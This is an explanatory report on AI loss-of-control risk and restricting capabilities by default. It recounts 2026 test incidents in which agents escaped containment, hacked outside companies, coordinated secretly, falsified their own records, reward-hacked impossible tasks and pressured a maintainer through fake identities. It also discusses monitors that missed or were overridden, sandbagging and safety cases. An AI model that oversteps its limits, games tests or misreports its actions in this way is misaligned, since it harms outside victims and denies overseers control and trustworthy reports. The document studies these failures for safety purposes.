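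Some abilities help with nearly any goal. An agent that books hotels and an agent that looks for mathematical proofs will both do better with more computing time, more accounts to log in to, and nobody switching them off. An agent does not need a survival instinct to benefit from avoiding shutdown. Suppose it has a 60% chance of finishing its task if it keeps running and no chance if someone stops it. Any step that makes a stop less likely then raises its expected score, unless its training has penalised such steps. This is why Bengio and colleagues list resistance to shutdown among the possible results of misalignment.

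The argument shows that gathering resources or avoiding shutdown would be useful to a system, but not that a given system will notice this or act on it. Until 2026, most of the evidence on whether systems do so came from contrived experiments.

### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues say society is in a "state of vulnerability" when advanced AI systems already have, or could acquire by themselves, enough resources, affordances, permissions and capabilities to cause loss of control, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. They expect society to reach this state because capabilities keep improving and companies and governments have strong economic and strategic reasons to give AI systems wider access and more important work.

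After that, loss of control needs only a catalyst, which could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", a failure that involves no misalignment. For example, an agent that manages a power grid might misread a sensor and cut off a region while trying to do exactly what its operators want. Stix and colleagues argue that malfunctions might still happen occasionally even if researchers solved alignment, because it is hard to guarantee in advance that they won't. They conclude that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever, and that people would have to work permanently to stop the state of vulnerability from leading to loss of control.

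Stix and colleagues do not estimate the probability of a serious catalyst, but their prediction that one will eventually occur depends on how the yearly chance changes. If it stayed at 2%, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be about 64%. If better safeguards halved it each year, the total chance would never rise above about 4%. The prediction is therefore safe only if safeguards stop improving or growing capabilities cancel the improvement. Stix and colleagues think the pressure to deploy makes that likely, and a sceptic should challenge this part of their argument.

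### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit a given piece of software and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research model that it never meant to release. The agents had no direct internet access, and each was supposed to work alone. OpenAI deliberately loosened other limits to find out the most that the models could do. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said that it had reduced the models' refusals of hacking requests and left out the filters that its products use to block dangerous activity. It also did not run its usual monitoring of the models' written reasoning on this test.

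From 8 July, agents launched by OpenAI exchanged messages through an internal service meant for installing software, and used a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and took credentials and some private data. By 19 July agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

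This started with tasks that the agents could not do. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. According to METR, the agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task, which the test's designers had not intended. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read about the test online and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they kept going to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the agents did not raise their scores by breaking into another company.

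Both accounts describe cheating on a test, but they differ slightly on motive. OpenAI considers the search for task solutions a primary driver. METR thinks the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

The agents' written reasoning is more mixed than the outcome. Some agents read the message board, described the activity as unethical and left. One paused because it had no authorisation to attack outside systems, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others stopped working on their own tasks and collected access, credentials and information that the group might use later. This is close to what the argument about generally useful resources predicts, although these agents were still trying to pass a test. Agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small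 falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

OpenAI blames four patterns of misalignment: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. It also found that a training run that contributed to the research model had reinforced complex cheating, which became more frequent during the run. The missing safeguards also contributed, since the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI later ran it with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software.

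People missed several chances to stop the agents. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the message board, but according to OpenAI's technical report, they judged that the test could continue. The service that hosted the board crashed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, before the leaders of the response understood what the board was for. Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July.

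METR's account is the best outside evidence, but it has some limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

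### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. A wider search later found a fourth incident, from January.

The tasks resembled OpenAI's. Anthropic gave each model a fictional scenario and told it to break into a target machine and retrieve a flag. Each model was told in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. The prompt did not limit where the model could look for the flag. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic had switched off the anti-hacking filters it uses on its released models.

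The models behaved quite differently from one another:

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. In all four runs its reasoning eventually recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early on, the model's reasoning called such an act "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then decided that it was in a simulation.
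- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. The models had received false information and had arguably acted on it reasonably. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind, after its researchers replayed parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when it was made clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same outputs one at a time, without the preceding task, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded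 that the models had shown "biased reasoning", meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way let the task continue, and "recklessness", a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The best-behaved model, a research model that had stopped by itself, went on attacking in most of the replays, so its earlier restraint may have been luck.

This reversal shows that the distinction Stix and colleagues draw between misalignment and pure malfunction can be hard to apply in practice. Anthropic had full transcripts, the models' written reasoning and the ability to rerun events, and still took weeks to move the same incidents from one category towards the other.

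### The UK AI Security Institute's test

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models, in which each agent was asked to find a piece of protected data in a simulated network. Anthropic's incidents began with a mistake about internet access, but AISI deliberately left the internet open so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker could. It also had the developers' filters switched off. Nobody told the agents not to act against outsiders, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training.

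In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. One agent also posted public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left.

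AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. The team found no resulting real-world harm. It also found that some task prompts had contained an error, which led agents to believe that no solution existed within the rules. This resembles the impossible tasks at OpenAI, but the error cannot fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent behaved this way even with correct instructions.

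In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the scenario to investigate whether Mythos 5 thought its victims were real people. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The Indian Express article *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the researchers repeatedly edited the model's summary of events to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, and that the rate of attack did not fall.

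That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 stopped once the evidence was unambiguous. The scenarios differed, and a model may give less weight to a statement in a summary than to evidence it finds itself. The model may also have treated the statement as part of a simulation, which it was in these replays.

For *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic replayed the run from a chosen point. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. This is about the clearest evidence from the incidents that propensity is a separate link in the chain from capability, because the models faced the same situation with the same tools and one attacked far more often. Differences in skill could explain part of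 the gap, but starting an attack takes less skill than completing one.

### Intended skill, unintended conduct

None of these cases is a pure example of an unwanted capability causing trouble. All three organisations were deliberately measuring hacking skill. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to know how good their models were at it so they could decide which safeguards to add before release. The testers were trying to bring out a skill that would be unwanted in most products, but they did not want the models to attack people and companies that had nothing to do with the test.

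Some of the other abilities that the agents used fit the definition of an unwanted capability better. AISI was not testing whether a model could invent people and use them to pressure a stranger. OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of the ExploitGym agents, and had not asked them to organise themselves or find a way to falsify transcripts. It believes that their habit of finding each other grew out of training that taught agents to work together on the same task.

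The models got access to the internet in different ways. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their containment. Anthropic had connected its models to the internet by accident, as had Meta, which disclosed a similar case, and AISI had done so deliberately. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, complained to Scientific American that people had lumped the incidents together, though he said that in all of them nobody was monitoring the tests properly. The difference matters for restriction by default. Anthropic could have prevented its incidents by closing the connection it thought it had closed, and AISI by opening less of the internet. At OpenAI the connection was supposed to be closed, and the models used their hacking ability to open it.

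### How likely is loss of control?

Experts disagree widely. Bengio and colleagues report that some consider outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible. Others reject this, either because they think AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

In February 2026 the report judged that AI systems fell well short of the capabilities needed for loss of control. Agents reliably failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to surprises. They could not complete key steps of copying themselves, such as passing cloud-computing companies' identity checks. Most importantly, loss of control would require a system to combine many capabilities over a long period in the real world, which the report considered beyond systems at the time. It also noted that the length of task agents could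 handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Much of that assessment no longer held by August. The agents in Anthropic's incidents worked for 10 to 34 hours at a stretch. The OpenAI agents kept up a campaign for days, divided the work among themselves, broke into real companies and tampered with their own records. AISI says its incident was the first time it had seen risks around autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. OpenAI calls its own incident a "warning shot" and says today's capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible.

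The sceptics can still point out that, by the report's definition, control was never lost in these incidents. People stopped the agents by stopping the runs, and regaining control was neither impossible nor, as far as anyone has reported, extremely costly. On the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, the incidents are probably deviations, since none of the published accounts describes damage anywhere near $1.4 billion. Anthropic found no case in its own four incidents of a model coordinating with others, hiding evidence or pursuing a goal beyond its task. A system that did take over a company's computers would still depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs.

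It is less clear how the incidents affect the case for relying on monitoring. OpenAI reports that its current system for reading models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face, and Anthropic says that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour it saw. But these monitors were not running on the tests in question, and when an older tool did raise an alarm in June, people let the test continue. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. Anthropic did not find the January incident until August. The agents were easy to contain once somebody knew about them, but this is limited reassurance when detection can take months.

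The conditions were also artificial, with safeguards off and models instructed to hack, which limits what the results show about other settings. AISI acknowledges that it saw only a small number of events under very specific conditions in its own test and cannot say how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction also suggests that the conditions matter. But even rare misbehaviour adds up over many runs. If a model misbehaved in one run out of 20 without safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 2,000, and a company that made 100,000 such runs would still have about 50 cases. Developers will also keep testing their most capable models with the safeguards off, since that is how they find out what the models can do.

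Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation and nothing is real. They note that Mythos 5's reasons for believing this were often invalid, and that it frequently attacked in cases where its own answers acknowledged real harm. But the belief is correct in a simulated test, so such tests can never fully show how a model would act if it were sure its victims were real.

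Some evidence suggests that models can become less prone to harmful actions as they become more capable. In Anthropic's replication of the package attack, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic suspects that changes in training explain the improvement but could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

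Nobody has a sound method for estimating the probability that an unwanted capability would lead to loss of control. Stix and colleagues explicitly decline to estimate it, and Bengio and colleagues say there isn't yet enough evidence to determine whether today's capabilities and propensities would grow to the point of causing loss of control.

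## The argument for restricting capabilities by default

Long before language models, security engineers had to protect computers without knowing every way somebody might break in. In a 1975 tutorial on protecting information in computer systems, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of MIT explained why this is so hard. Preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so designers can prove that a system meets it only by showing that they have anticipated every possible threat. Nobody had a method for doing that with a large system. Testers had broken into every one of the many general-purpose systems they had tried, including some whose designers had made security an important goal.

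### Permission rather than exclusion

Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles, which do not guarantee security. Under one of them, least privilege, every program and user works with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A faulty program can then damage only what its privileges let it reach, and investigators have fewer programs to check if somebody misuses a privilege. The military rule of "need-to-know" applies the same idea to secrets.

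The principle of fail-safe defaults is about what happens when nobody has made a decision. Saltzer and Schroeder credit it to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." In a large system, designers will always give some items too little thought. Suppose an administrator forgets one file out of 10,000. If the system refuses access by default, nobody can open the file, and the first employee who needs it will complain, which alerts the administrator to the mistake. If the system allows access by default, anybody can open the file, and nobody has a reason to complain.

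*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the everyday example of a shop's emergency exit, which nobody can use to enter and the people inside may use only in an emergency. Levchenko (2017) still taught from the 1975 paper in *Principles*, his slides for a university computer security course.

The tutorial also contains two warnings that apply to AI. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish protection from features that only prevent mistakes, and they think a feature has little value as protection if users can deliberately bypass it. A model's trained refusals look a lot like such a feature, because they stop people who ask plainly but often fail against jailbreaks. Saltzer and Schroeder also warn that concentrating on a few mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, can give "false confidence in the system as a whole".

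### From files to language models

The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper applied this thinking to language models in a 2023 post on "safely-scoped" models, which have only the knowledge their intended use requires. He objected that models are sometimes good at things their developers have tried hard to make them bad at. He described fine-tuning as "learning a thin wrapper around general-purpose mechanisms" and cited studies in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples.

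Casper used "active scoping" for blocklisting a model's abilities and "passive scoping" for allowlisting them. He saw scoping as a way to prevent failures that developers cannot trigger in tests or even anticipate, such as a hidden backdoor or a model that pretends to be aligned. Developers do not need to foresee such a failure if the model lacks the abilities it would use.

He denied that this was a hidden argument for narrow AI, since many systems need broad abilities, though none needs every ability. An image generator, for example, can be useful without being able to make fake pornography of real people.

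Casper also set a demanding standard for success. A model that should contain no knowledge useful to a bioterrorist should fail a test on making pathogens even if the questions are in a rare language, the user tries a jailbreak, somebody has fine-tuned the model a little, or the prompt contains the relevant research papers. It should still pass a school biology exam. It should also be safer than an ordinary model prompted to act as if it lacked that knowledge, which Casper considered a low bar.

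His example is a forbidden subject, however, so testers know what to test for. With passive scoping, many of the abilities that should be gone have never been named, so nobody can write a test for each of them. This weakens the comparison with files. A computer that denies access by default has a mechanism that refuses each request, whereas a model that accidentally kept an unwanted skill will use it. Users would complain about a missing useful skill, as they do when someone forgets to give them access to a file, but their complaints would not reveal a dangerous skill that remained.

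Hernandez, in *On Passive-Scoping as a method for Large Language Model Robustness to Jailbreaks*, a 2025 thesis at MIT, connects Casper's idea explicitly to least privilege and to loss of control. Hernandez argues that current safeguards burden developers with anticipating every attack and every bad capability, and that passive scoping eases concerns about both jailbreaks and loss of control. (The thesis also tests a way of doing this inside a trained model, which improved safety but left room for improvement.)

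Restricting capabilities could help with both jailbreaks, where a hostile user puts the model's skills to harmful use, and active loss of control, where the system does so itself. Restriction does not depend on who is trying to use the skill.

Two other groups reach the same principle from more commercial concerns. Delcourt, Baek, Hernandez and colleagues want a company's chatbot to stick to the company's business. They note that people disagree on a full list of unacceptable uses, whereas an organisation can say what its own service is for. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, object that AI companies give every user the same weights, with every capability that remains after alignment training, whatever the user's task.

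### The premises, and how well they hold

The argument that restriction by default reduces the risk of losing control can be set out in six premises.

1. Training gives models some capabilities that could help a system escape human control.
2. Developers cannot foresee all of these capabilities.
3. Training a model to refuse leaves the capability in place.
4. Developers can say what a system needs for its intended use.
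5. They can withhold most other capabilities without ruining the ones the system needs.
6. A system cannot use a capability it lacks, whatever its propensities.

If all six are true, withholding capabilities by default lowers the risk of active loss of control.

The argument assumes that some capabilities help a system escape control. The evidence for this is strongest for hacking, which OpenAI's agents used to get out of their test environment in July 2026, and weaker for persuasion and self-copying. The assumption does not cover passive loss of control.

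Developers fail to foresee some capabilities. OpenAI did not expect GPT-2 to learn French, and by Anthropic's account nobody there trained Mythos Preview to hack. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu et al., 2026) describes AI capabilities as "discovered after training", whereas aircraft designers write a specification first. But how much developers miss depends on how finely one divides capabilities. A blocklist with the single entry "hacking" covers techniques nobody has thought of yet, and the International AI Safety Report already lists seven kinds of capability that matter for control. A developer might therefore foresee most kinds of danger while missing most of the particular cases. For example, some agents organised themselves through a service meant for installing software, which probably nobody would have put on a list.

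The premise that refusals leave a capability in place is the best supported, since jailbreaks and cheap fine-tuning can both get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. Refusals still reduce how often ordinary use goes wrong, so the premise shows only that they cannot replace removing the capability.

Developers can list what a system needs more easily when its purpose is narrow. In an afternoon, they could write most of the list for a chatbot that answers questions about parcels. But a general assistant would need most of what people know, so withholding the rest would restrict it very little.

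The analogy with computer security is weakest when applied to a model's skills. In Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, a "capability" is an unforgeable ticket which proves that its holder may use a certain object. That is close to what AI researchers call a permission, so least privilege carries over almost unchanged to an agent's tools and accounts, but less easily to its skills. A file has a name and a boundary, so an operating system can check every attempt to open it, whereas skills overlap, and a neural network has no obvious point at which to check whether a skill may be used. Rauba and colleagues treat this as the main obstacle and ask what "access" could mean inside a language model.

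Developers would have to test whether they can withhold the rest without ruining the product. The answer probably varies by subject, because hacking has far more in common with ordinary programming than making a pathogen has with answering questions about parcels.

The last premise is true by definition, but a system that lacks a capability may later gain it from web access, a user's prompt or further training. That is why Casper included fine-tuning and research papers among his tests.

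Even if every premise holds, restriction by default may not be better than a good blocklist. That depends on how many unwanted capabilities developers fail to anticipate compared with how many they cannot separate from the ones they want.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a model would pick up 100 harmful capabilities in ordinary training, developers foresee a share *f* of them, and an attempt to remove one succeeds with probability *r*. A blocklist then removes 100*fr* on average and leaves 100(1 − *fr*).

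Restriction by default does not require developers to foresee unwanted capabilities, but it cannot remove one that is bound up with a wanted skill. If a share *s* of 100 unwanted capabilities are bound up in this way, developers can try to remove the other 100(1 − *s*). If they succeed with a share *r* of those, 100(1 − *r*(1 − *s*)) remain.

If *f* = 0.7, *r* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.2, the blocklist leaves 37 of 100 harmful capabilities (30 that nobody foresaw and 7 that developers tried and failed to remove). Restriction by default leaves 28 (20 that developers could not separate and 8 that they tried and failed to remove).

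Because *r* appears in both formulas in the same way, it cancels out of the comparison. Restriction by default does better whenever *s* is less than 1 − *f*, that is, when the inseparable share is smaller than the unforeseen share. The table uses *r* = 0.9 throughout.

| Share foreseen (*f*) | Share inseparable (*s*) | Left by a blocklist | Left by restriction by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 37 | 28 |
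| 0.7 | 0.3 | 37 | 37 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 37 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 55 | 28 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 19 | 28 |

The numbers are invented, and the model makes three simplifications that matter.

This calculation counts all capabilities equally. Developers presumably look for the worst dangers first, so the 30 capabilities they miss may be less dangerous than average. If those 30 carried only a tenth of the total danger, the effective value of *f* would be 0.9 and the blocklist would be the better option. The inseparable capabilities may be more dangerous than average, because planning and programming are useful both for ordinary work and for escaping control. It is better to treat *f* and *s* as shares of the total danger than as shares of the number of capabilities.

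This comparison assumes that removal works equally well under both approaches. A developer with a blocklist can target a named capability and test whether it is gone, which is harder for capabilities nobody has named. If *r* stays at 0.9 for the blocklist, restriction by default needs an *r* of at least 0.79 to keep its lead in the first row.

The basic comparison also lets the blocklist remove inseparable capabilities without counting the wanted skills lost, which favors the blocklist. If foresight and separability are unrelated, 14 of the 70 foreseen capabilities are inseparable from wanted skills, and removing them would also remove some of those skills. A developer unwilling to lose those skills would leave about 50 harmful capabilities instead of 37. Restriction by default would then do better at any value of *f* below 1.

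A developer can use both methods. If a blocklist then worked equally well on the 28 capabilities left by restriction by default, about 10 would remain, again with some loss of useful skills.

Reducing the number of surviving capabilities could lower the risk more than proportionally, because loss of control would probably require several of them together. If an escape required three particular capabilities and each survived independently, all three would survive about 5% of the time under the blocklist and 2% under restriction by default. Independence is doubtful, though, because a product that needed, say, planning, programming and modelling what people believe would keep all three.

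### Arguing that a system is unable to do harm

A developer who has withheld dangerous capabilities still has to convince other people that the system lacks them. One way to do this is with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already write them. Lee and colleagues divide a safety case into a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that links the two.

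*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments that an AI system is safe into four types. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system can be trusted not to cause one, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. An argument from inability requires the strictest limits on capability, because it has to hold in any realistic setting, even if the developer published the weights and removed all restrictions.

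Removing a capability from the weights can support an argument from inability. Limiting an agent's tools can support only an argument from control. That argument also requires the developer to keep the weights secure, because a thief could run the model without the limits. Clymer and colleagues also class unlearning as a control argument, and they want developers to keep checking that the model has not reacquired the knowledge.

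Take an outcome that Clymer and colleagues use as an illustration, in which AI systems acquire destructive power by themselves. The developer builds the argument in steps:

- A red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, works out how the outcome could come about. For example, a system might copy itself across the internet and earn money until it had large resources.
- The red team designs a safe proxy task that any system capable of this could also do, such as opening an account on a website that pays for small online jobs.
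- The developer fine-tunes the model on human demonstrations of the task, and the model still fails.
- The developer shows that this kind of fine-tuning reliably brings out a capability if the model has it.
- The developer shows that the model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
- The red team shows that it is about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the users and the AI systems themselves.

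The fine-tuning is meant to bring out capabilities that ordinary tests miss. Clymer and colleagues prefer training on demonstrations to reinforcement learning, which can reward a successful strategy only after the model happens to try it. They admit that researchers have a poor understanding of when the method works. The model might be able to reach the goal in a different way from the one demonstrated, the training might fail for technical reasons, or an advanced system might resist it.

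Fine-tuning can also teach a capability to a model that never learned it, so successful fine-tuning doesn't show that the model already had the capability. The developer would have to report how much training it took.

Requiring the red team to find the dangerous strategies brings back the problem of foresight. Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams will miss some, so they recommend a margin of safety, which developers can show by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task. Restricting capabilities by default could make this margin much easier to show. If a parcel chatbot cannot do school chemistry, its developer does not need to list every chemical weapon. This approach does not work for planning or for modelling what people believe, because many useful agents need both.

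Google DeepMind has published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. DeepMind claims that a misaligned AI would need both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness to cause such harm, and uses proxy tasks to argue that the model does not have both. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months examining the argument. They praised its clarity but disputed its theory of harm.

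The reviewers' main counterexamples involve no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, somebody with privileged access made one change that ordinary checks let through. The CrowdStrike case is stronger because the reviewers count financial losses as severe harm only above $1 billion, which Knight Capital did not reach. Neither company was dealing with an AI, but the cases undercut the claim that ordinary oversight stops anyone without exceptional stealth from doing severe harm.

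Barrett and colleagues also point out that Google DeepMind is working to build some of the abilities its safety case assumes its models lack, because situational awareness makes a product more useful. They want the safety case to state what behaviour would make it invalid. The published case also doesn't make clear whether it covers only the model or also its tools, memory and surrounding software. This is a serious gap, because those additions alone can make a system much more capable.

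The company's wider policy is written on the assumption that a model's lack of dangerous abilities will eventually stop being a reason to consider it safe. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 describes an exploratory way to detect when a model's reasoning gives it the potential to undermine human control without further safeguards. The April 2026 version lists a tracked capability level for stealth and situational awareness. Inability is already no longer a valid safety argument for some dangers, such as hacking, where OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra's capability "critical".

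### Arguments from good disposition

The alternative is to argue that a system could do harm but will not, which Clymer and colleagues call an argument from trustworthiness. The developer tests the system in many situations, finds that it consistently has some safe property, such as following the developer's rules, and argues that the system will still have that property once deployed.

Rare failures make the second part difficult. Clymer and colleagues compare them to a brake cable that snaps too rarely to fail in testing, though some cables will snap once the manufacturer has sold enough cars. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs will miss the problem about nine times out of ten. Conditions also change between testing and use, and a model might behave well on purpose until it has a good opportunity to misbehave.

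Testing for inability avoids some of this because testers do not have to wait for a rare lapse. They can tell the model to attempt the dangerous task, train it to succeed and give it generous resources. But the two types of argument are not fully independent, because a model that deliberately underperforms can make an argument from inability look sound. The developer therefore has to show either that the model is trying or that fine-tuning would expose any deliberate underperformance.

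Clymer and colleagues think that making a solid case that advanced systems are trustworthy will probably require fundamental research advances. They rate tests for dangerous capabilities as practical and potentially strong, but not very scalable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicts that early safety cases will rely on systems' inability to cause harm, and that later ones will need other arguments once systems cross dangerous capability thresholds.

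### Bostrom's objection

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes capability control, which limits what an AI can do, from motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. He recommends capability control only as a supplement to alignment, because he expects more intelligent systems to be better at finding flaws in the limits people put on them. Capability control would therefore be least reliable for the most intelligent systems, where people need it most.

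He worries even about a system that only answers questions, because it might word its answers to steer people towards a hidden goal. He suggests building several slightly different systems and showing people an answer only if all of them agree. The science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge had described a similar risk in 1993. He imagined being locked up by guards who thought a million times more slowly than he did, and had little doubt that over the years he could offer them "helpful advice" that would also set him free.

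Bostrom's objection is strongest against limits placed around a capable system, such as a closed network. OpenAI's agents found a way out of one in 2026, even though they were far from superintelligent. The objection is weaker against removing the capability itself, since a system that cannot hack could not escape that way. But a superintelligence would by definition be good at nearly everything, and could presumably relearn whatever its developers had left out.

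Hernandez claims only that passive scoping mitigates the worry about loss of control, which is compatible with Bostrom's view. In practice, the disagreement is over how long developers can rely mainly on restriction while alignment remains unsolved. Clymer and colleagues think that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities, such as supporting itself financially while copying itself across the internet. A company that sorts parcels doesn't need such a system, so restricting capabilities by default could let it argue for years that its AI is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. The leading AI laboratories are trying to build systems of roughly the kind Clymer and colleagues describe, so they may have to give up that argument much sooner.

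## Restricting what a model learns by filtering its training data

Data filtering removes text from the training data to keep a model from learning a particular capability. This spares the developer from having to remove the capability later, which Rathi and Radford consider extremely hard. Most leading laboratories filter their pretraining data to some extent, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found no developer that had published exactly what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. The most detailed evidence therefore comes from smaller models that researchers trained to study filtering.

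### How filtering works

Researchers start by choosing a forget domain, which the model should be bad at, and a retain domain, which it should stay good at. Drawing the boundary between them takes some work. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they could not train models large enough to show real dangerous skills. They treated biology as the retained subject closest to medicine. Their "medicine" covers symptoms, drugs, virology and neurology but not psychiatry, epidemiology or childcare, mostly because they followed the topics in the medical exams they planned to use as tests.

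Developers then label the data automatically, because a pretraining set has at least hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on biological threats. A program searched the training data for those terms and cleared the roughly 91% of documents that contained too few of them to need further checking. The rest could go to a classifier, a small network trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to distinguish instructions for making a pathogen from harmless text, such as advice to cover your cough. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

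The simplest way to remove the material is to delete every document that the classifier flags, but this wastes a lot of text. Rathi and Radford trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the pages as medical, yet only half of the tokens on those pages were about medicine. Deleting documents also misses a lot, since only about 23% of all the pages contained no medical tokens at all. (GPT-2 picked up its French from stray passages of this kind.)

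Rathi and Radford also filtered individual tokens, in two ways. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens, but training does not adjust its weights to predict them. Removal replaces the tokens with a blank marker, so the model never sees them.

The researchers pretrain the filtered model and an unfiltered one of the same size from scratch, then test both on both domains. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right on WMDP-Bio, a standard test of knowledge related to biological threats with four options per question. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately.

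Finally, the researchers attack their own model by fine-tuning it on text from the forget domain. The more training it takes to restore the capability, the more tamper-resistant the model is. They usually compare the result with that of unlearning, in which developers alter a finished model to remove the capability.

### Filtering out dual-use biology

O'Brien and colleagues, at the research group EleutherAI and UK AISI, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted the models to lack dual-use biology knowledge, which helps both ordinary research and weapons work. Their stronger filter deleted every document with enough key terms, without using the classifier. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.4% in a final stretch of higher-quality, more specialised text. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder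 version of WMDP-Bio, and the researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

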